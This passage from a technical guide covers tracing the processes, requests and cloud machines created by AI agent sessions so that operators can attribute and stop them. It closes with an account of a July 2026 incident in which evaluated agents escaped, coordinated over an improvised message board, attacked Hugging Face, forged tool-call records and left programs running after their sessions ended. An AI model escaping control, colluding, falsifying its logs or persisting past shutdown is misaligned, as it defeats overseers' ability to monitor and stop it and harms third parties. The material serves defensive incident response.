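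The session's source identity is also lost at this point, because the function's role session did not start from the agent's credentials. The problem therefore extends beyond MCP. CloudFormation, which creates groups of resources from a template, normally acts with the caller's permissions but uses a separate role if the caller supplies one, according to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*.

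To trace an agent's work through a function, an investigator needs the log entry for the invocation, which contains the agent's source identity, and the entries for what the function did. Those later entries can identify the function in the `inScopeOf` field. If two sessions invoke the function at once, its name and the time aren't enough to tell which session led to which action. The operator can have the function accept a session ID as input and write it to its own log and to any resource it creates. Alternatively, the operator can forbid agents from invoking functions that have more permissions than the agents have.

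### What the cloud log and tags miss

By default, CloudTrail does not log what AWS calls data events, which include reading, writing or deleting a stored file and invoking a Lambda function. The log therefore does not link an agent to the functions it invokes unless the operator turns data events on. AWS also classifies the requests that its MCP servers pass on as data events. An operator who uses those servers can launch a test machine through one to check that the launch appears in the log.

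Some resources can't have tags, such as individual DNS records and the access keys of user accounts on AWS. A tag search won't find these, so only the log shows that a session created them. One remedy is to give agents an AWS account that nobody else uses. Anything in that account then came from some agent, even if it has no tag.

A machine can launch other machines. Suppose the first machine that `collect.py` launches uses its own role to launch a third. The log entry for the third machine has no source identity or session tags, but its role session name is the first machine's ID, for example `i-0a41c7e2EXAMPLE`. An investigator can search for that ID in the earlier launch entries and find `s-7f3a` there. The investigator has to repeat the search for each generation of machines. If agents don't need machines with roles, the operator can withhold the `iam:PassRole` permission, which a caller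 needs to assign a role to a machine.

Services that launch machines on a schedule or in response to load break the link to the session in a different way. An Auto Scaling group uses a role that belongs to the AWS service, so a new machine's log entry identifies the service and not the session. The group copies its own tags to each machine it launches only if its creator turned that option on. AWS does not let customers revoke sessions of such service-linked roles, which is another reason to delete the group itself.

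Keys stored in files are the most serious failure, because requests signed with them carry none of the session's labels. The operator can make such a key less useful by restricting where it works, for example with a rule that denies the build account's requests unless they come from the build servers' addresses. `collect.py` would then receive an error, and CloudTrail would log the refused launch with its source address.

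### Other clouds, Kubernetes and sandbox providers

Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Kubernetes (a system for running containers) all let operators label resources. None has an exact equivalent of AWS's session tags, so operators have to put the session ID in the identity itself.

| Platform | How to identify the session in the audit log | How to label and remove what it created |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | A service account for each session, or an outside identity whose subject contains the session ID | Labels on resources, or a project for each session |
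| Azure | A managed identity or service principal for each session | Tags on resources, or a resource group for each session |
| Kubernetes | A service account for each session | Labels on objects, or a namespace for each session |

On Google Cloud, the harness can use an external identity instead of creating an account for every session. It signs a token containing the session ID, and Google exchanges the token for temporary credentials through Workload Identity Federation. Like CloudTrail, Google's audit logs omit most data reads by default.

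Deleting an Azure resource group deletes everything in it. Azure Policy can reject resources without a tag, or copy a tag from the group to each resource so that a script doesn't have to supply one.

Deleting a Kubernetes namespace likewise removes the objects inside it, but leaves cluster-wide objects and any cloud load balancer whose removal failed. The problem with services also occurs in Kubernetes. If an agent creates a job, a controller creates the job's containers, and the audit log attributes them to the controller. Owner references, which point from each object to the one that created it, link the containers back to the job. Recent versions of Kubernetes also log an ID for each service account token, which an investigator can use like AWS's access key ID.

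Sandbox providers also offer labels, though E2B calls them metadata and Modal calls them tags (Daytona calls them labels). The operator sets them through the provider's API and can later list the sandboxes that match. Putting the session ID in a label makes it easy to find sandboxes that a crashed harness left running. The labels apply only to the sandbox, so if generated code launches a machine on AWS, that machine doesn't receive them.

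### The two virtual machines with each kind of credential

In the first version of the example, the only keys in the sandbox are the credentials issued for the third tool call, and `collect.py` uses them to launch both machines. In the second version, it launches them with the build account's key, as in the original example.

| | Credentials issued to the session | Build account's key from a file |
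|---|---|---|
| Caller in CloudTrail | Role `agent-sandbox`, role session `s-7f3a-call-03` | User `nightly-build` |
| Source identity | `s-7f3a` | None |
| `agent-session` tag on the machines | `s-7f3a` | None |
| Machines traced to the session | 2 | 0 |
| Machines traced to the tool call | 2 | 0 |
| Effect of denying `s-7f3a` | Blocks further requests | None |

With the issued credentials, an operator can find both machines by tag within seconds. Even if the role did not require tags, the two launch entries would contain the machines' IDs and the session's source identity.

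An account-wide rule that every machine needs an owner tag might not help when an agent uses the build key. If the rule copies the owner from the credentials, AWS would require the tag `nightly-build`, which is valid but wrong. The remaining evidence is the address that sent the requests. If other sandboxes share that address, the operator also needs the egress proxy's log to find the right session.

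The operator also has to disable the build key to stop further launches, and tonight's builds will fail until someone replaces it.

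## Joining the records and measuring what is missing

An operator who has harness spans, a process log, a proxy log and a cloud audit log still has four partial accounts of a session. Joining them produces a lineage graph whose nodes are sessions, tool calls, processes, requests, files and machines, and whose links each connect an effect to its cause.

### One session ID in every record

The join is simplest if every record contains the same session ID. Each system has its own rules for the values it accepts, so the ID should satisfy the strictest of them. For example, Kubernetes labels can have up to 63 characters, and Google Cloud labels can't contain capital letters. A short ID made of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens works in both and in an AWS source identity, and leaves room for a suffix such as `-call-03`.

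| Record | Where the session ID is | What identifies the tool call | Keys it shares with other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness spans and log | An attribute on each span | The tool call's span ID | Process ID and start time of the shell |
| Process log | Cgroup path, or container name plus the sandbox table | The call's cgroup, or the fork events back to its shell | Process ID and start time; source port of each connection |
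| Proxy log | A field that the proxy fills in from the sandbox table | A command token, if the program sent one | Source port; IDs of new machines |
| Cloud log | Source identity | Role session name | Access key ID; machine ID |
| Machine tags | `agent-session` | Nothing | Machine ID |

The sandbox table is the harness's list of which session held which sandbox, and when. Mistakes in it are serious because they affect every event in a sandbox. If the harness records the end of a session one minute late and the next session has already started, a minute of the new session's work is attributed to the old one.

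### Exact keys first, then time

The order of the steps matters, because a guess made early can hide an exact match that arrives later.

1. Give each event its own ID, convert all times to UTC and keep the original entry.
2. Merge duplicates. A machine launch can appear in both the proxy log and the cloud log, but the machine ID shows that it is one machine.
3. Join events that share an exact key.
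4. Compare times only for events that still have no session or no tool call, and keep every candidate that fits.
5. Leave the rest unattributed.

Take the request for item 4471 that the proxy logged at 10:00:03. The proxy log contains its source port. The process log shows that worker 4203 had a connection open from that port at that moment, that `collect.py` (4201) forked the worker, and that shell 4200 forked `collect.py`. The harness's log shows that the third tool call started shell 4200. In the graph, with each effect on the left and its cause on the right, this becomes:

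```
request 3c9a71e05bd2468f  <-  process 4203      recorded   source port
process 4203              <-  process 4201      recorded   fork event
process 4201              <-  process 4200      recorded   fork event
process 4200              <-  call s-7f3a/03    recorded   harness log
cron job                  <-  call s-7f3a/03    inferred   changed file and time
```

The third column separates links that a system recorded from links that somebody inferred afterwards. If any link on the path from an effect to its session is inferred, the whole attribution is inferred. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, proposes a similar attribute called provenance origin and a second, trace assurance, for how well a record is protected against modification. Trace assurance is worth storing too, because a link from a log file inside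 the sandbox is weaker than one from the cloud provider's log.

Matching by time has to allow for clock errors. If the sandbox and proxy clocks may differ by up to two seconds, the operator has to extend each tool call's window by two seconds at both ends, which adds more candidate matches. The graph also changes as late records arrive. A machine with no link to a session in the graph at 10:04 may have one at 10:10, after the cloud log's records arrive.

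### The joined record of the 20 effects

Suppose the session has its own container, and the process log records fork, exec and exit events along with the source port of each connection. The proxy decrypts all traffic and logs the IDs of new machines. `collect.py` uses the build account's key, as in the original example.

| Effect | Number | Harness spans | Process log | Proxy log | Cloud log | Joined, to the session | Joined, to the tool call |
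|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker processes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Web requests | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Polling script | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cron job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Virtual machines | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 19 |

Each of the four middle columns counts what can be traced to the session using only one source and the sandbox table. The last column counts only recorded links.

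Joining the logs helps most when tracing effects to individual tool calls. The process log alone links five effects to a tool call, and the proxy log alone links none. Joining both with the harness's log of each shell links 19.

If the process recorder doesn't log connections, the 12 requests and two launches can be matched to the call only by time. The total is then five recorded and up to 14 inferred. In either case, the cron job's link is inferred from `collect.py` changing the cron file and the job later running the new entry.

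If `collect.py` had used credentials issued to its session, the operator could also trace both machines through the cloud log. The total would still be 20, but they would have two independent records of each launch and could notice if one went missing.

### A test with known actions

Those totals are reliable only if every recorder works and every key matches. To measure how often they do, an operator can run test sessions whose effects are known in advance. The harness should receive a fixed sequence of tool calls, because a model might choose different actions each time. Each action includes a random marker, such as a program argument, a path in a web address or a machine name. A separate answer list records the session and tool call for each marker. The joining program must not use the markers, because real sessions don't have them.

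Several sessions should run at once, on shared hosts if production uses them. With only one session running, nearly every guess would be right. Including a session in which the agent only answers a question also helps, because any effect attributed to that session is an error.

Two figures summarise the result:

- Coverage is the number of correctly attributed effects divided by the number of all effects.
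- Wrong attribution is the number of effects attributed to the wrong session divided by the number attributed to any session.

The denominators differ because coverage measures how much of the session an investigator would find, while wrong attribution measures how often a link in the graph would lead to the wrong session.

Suppose ten sessions each produce the 20 effects of the worked example, for a total of 200. Invented results might look like this:

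| Type of break | Effects | Correct | Wrong | No session | Coverage | Wrong attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprocess | 40 | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% | 0% |
| New HTTP client | 120 | 108 | 6 | 6 | 90% | 5.3% |
| Background script | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 12.5% |
| Cloud call with raw credentials | 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 33.3% |
| Total | 200 | 168 | 12 | 20 | 84% | 6.7% |

The 84% total is misleadingly high because web requests make up 60% of the effects. The operator would find only eight of the 20 machines, and machines are the effects that cost money and can run for months. The figures for each type of break therefore matter more than the total.

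The same results can be split by whether the links were recorded or inferred. Suppose 150 of the 180 attributions used only recorded links, and one of those was wrong. The other 30 relied on inferred links, and 11 of those were wrong. Discarding the inferred links would lower coverage from 84% to 74.5% (149 of 200) and wrong attribution from 6.7% to 0.7%. An investigator looking for leads may want to keep the inferred links. A program that kills processes automatically should ignore them, since more than a third of the attributions that rely on them point to the wrong session.

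Small samples limit what a good result can prove. If none of 20 attributed machines is assigned to the wrong session, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a 95% confidence limit. With 120 attributed requests and no errors, the limit is about 2.5%. That figure is too low because the 12 requests in a session tend to succeed or fail together, so extra sessions are more informative than extra requests.

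The operator should compute both figures again for tool calls, because an effect can be matched to the right session but the wrong call. Matching the session is enough to stop the run but not to explain it.

There is no obvious ready-made test to use instead. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks in 25 entries and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark. Their chain is also mainly the agent's own steps, such as retrieving a document, calling a tool or using stored memory. A lineage benchmark would need to add processes, background jobs and rented machines.

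### Counting events with no session

A test with known actions covers only the breaks that its designer thought of. The reverse check starts from everything that happened and identifies events with no session. It needs lists that don't depend on the graph: all processes on the agents' hosts, all requests and connections that left the sandboxes, and all machines in the cloud account. These lists should include firewall records because connections that bypassed the proxy appear only there.

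An operator might get these figures for one day:

| | Observed | Traced to a session | Known service or job | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 52,000 | 51,300 | 640 | 60 (0.12%) |
| Requests and connections | 18,000 | 17,910 | 0 | 90 (0.5%) |
| Machines | 25 | 21 | 2 | 2 (8%) |

The two unexplained machines deserve attention first. They could easily have gone into the "known" column, because the build account, a known user of the cloud, launched them. To prevent this, the check should accept a machine as a build machine only if the build system recorded a build that needed it. `collect.py` could use the build account's key, but it did not create a matching build.

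The unexplained counts are most useful when tracked over time. If they jump after an update to the harness or the sandbox image, something in the join has probably broken. The reverse check can't find false links, because a process linked to the wrong session still has a session. It also misses anything that happens on a machine the operator has no records for.

### Stopping a session from the graph

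At 10:05, the four workers have exited and the 12 requests are complete, so 16 of the worked example's effects are over. The polling script and the two machines are still running, the cron entry is set to run tonight, and the build key still works. The operator can deal with these in the following order, which removes the means of starting new work before stopping the work already running.

1. Stop new tool calls and stop issuing credentials to the session. Leave the harness running until it has sent its spans.
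2. Cut the sandbox's egress, including connections that are already open.
3. Deny the session's cloud identity, and disable any other key that the graph shows it used. Here that is the build key.
4. Delete whatever can start or replace work later, such as the cron entry or an Auto Scaling group.
5. Save the process list and kill the session's cgroup, then any linked processes outside it.
6. Copy any disks needed as evidence and delete the machines.

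A person should check each inferred link before acting on it, because the process at the other end may belong to another customer.

The operator then has to confirm that nothing remains. The session's cgroup should be empty, the firewall should show no open connections from the sandbox, and every machine ID in the graph should belong to a deleted machine. The cloud log should contain no successful request from the session's identity or the build key after the denial took effect.

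One clean result is not conclusive, so the operator should repeat the check once the policy change has reached every service and the cloud log is up to date, and again after 02:00, when the cron job would have run. The operator should also run the reverse check, because a process that the graph missed may appear there without a session.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That does part of step 1, but the polling script and the machines can keep running because they need no more output from the model.

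Agents have already relied on this difference. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that left small programs behind to report on how their work was scored. The programs were meant to send their findings to other agents after the agent that wrote them had stopped running.

### The July 2026 incident

That investigation concerned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the largest real test of attribution so far. The agents that broke in had escaped while OpenAI was testing them on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack.

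These are the main dates for attribution, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face reconstructed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual identity-related requests |
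| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by combining weak signals from its security records, which it sorted with a language model. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which model had powered the agents. Attribution to OpenAI came four days after the disclosure and 11 days after the first reconstructed action.

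OpenAI and Hugging Face in effect joined their records by hand, using what OpenAI described as three exact matches between their investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. That account and the name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

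These keys identified the company but not the individual runs. Many research workloads shared one credential for OpenAI's internal package server, which the agents used to exchange messages. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, but the agents then found a way to write to the server without logging in. Neither method of access identified the run that had written a message.

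#### How investigators reconstructed the actions

The figure of roughly 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had taken over a sandbox on a third company's infrastructure and used it as a base. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with records from its own dataset-processing servers and API. It also used a language model to decode most of the encrypted payloads.

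The total therefore includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the real number may be higher. Much of the reconstruction also depended on luck. If the agents had deleted those logs, or if Hugging Face had failed to reach the machine, Hugging Face's own records would have shown the effects on its servers but far less of what the agents did elsewhere. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on another source of evidence, more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

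OpenAI had the other half of the chain, the transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls. Wijk and colleagues measured how complete these were by taking 100 random messages from the message board and searching for the tool call that had written each one. They found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, they identified the responsible agent but not the call. Given the sample size, probably between 86% and 97% of all messages on the board could be traced to an exact call.

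An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. When OpenAI sampled around 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only 25% to an agent in that set. The later set added every ExploitGym run from the period that mentioned the message board's location. Wijk and colleagues could discover the shortfall only because they started with messages, since a search that starts with transcripts can't reveal that one is missing.

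#### What was missing

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running `date`. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The checks came disproportionately from stretches with many known times. Even a 12-second error is too large to determine which of two overlapping tool calls sent a request.

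Container resets had erased some activity, about 3% to 4% of it by one estimate. Some messages also appeared after the transcript of the agent responsible had ended. A background process wrote one of them about three and a half hours later. The investigators suspect that the agent was still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but they couldn't rule out that the process had kept running after the agent stopped.

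Some of the records were also false. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs that an agent had made a tool call appear to run one command while a different one ran. The cases found were small tests, and better-hidden ones could have escaped notice. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with altered outputs in the transcripts. The two reports may refer to different logs. Either way, a process log that the agents could not reach would have shown which command really ran.

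Better attribution alone would not have stopped the agents. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package server as a message board. This was the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

#### The clean-up and the new monitoring

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still running with little traffic. A reverse check, such as counting running workloads with no approved owner, might have found it sooner.

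OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced that, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors would read the models' written reasoning in all training by trial and error and all evaluations that use tools. Such monitors existed before July but did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

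OpenAI also announced more sensors on host machines, a common standard for monitoring networks and identity systems, and tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Halting by type requires less lineage than halting one session, and it makes sense when hundreds of runs are working together. But it also stops uninvolved runs, and responders still need lineage to find what the halted runs left on other machines.

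#### Outside machines and found credentials

Most of the methods in the earlier sections stop working once an agent controls a machine that its operator doesn't own. The outside machine has no cgroup for the session and no recorder, and its requests don't pass through the operator's proxy. A `TRACEPARENT` value would reach it only if the agent sent one. Credentials that the agent finds on the internet, like the build key, have none of the session's labels.

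The best remaining place to record the link is the last system under the operator's control. In this incident, that was the package server, which forwarded the agents' requests to the internet. A proxy between the sandboxes and that server could have logged which run requested each outside address, even though the server's own outgoing requests had no session label. The operator could then have connected individual runs to the outside machine by matching those entries with logs from the machine, by exact request where possible and by time otherwise. Because several agents shared the machine, the operator would still have needed the machine's own logs to identify which run caused a particular action at Hugging Face.

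Process records from the sandbox would have helped trace the commands sent to the outside machine, but not what happened there. Some agents had also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so a recorder inside that virtual machine could no longer be trusted.

Investigators can match records between companies using the credentials that agents find. An operator could have its proxy store a keyed hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of every credential in an outgoing request. When another company reports a stolen token, it can safely share the token after revoking it, and the operator can search for the matching hash. If OpenAI had kept these hashes, its conversation with Hugging Face on 17 July might have connected the two investigations three days earlier. The search would miss tokens that an agent had encrypted or split before sending, and these agents encrypted and split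 many of their payloads.
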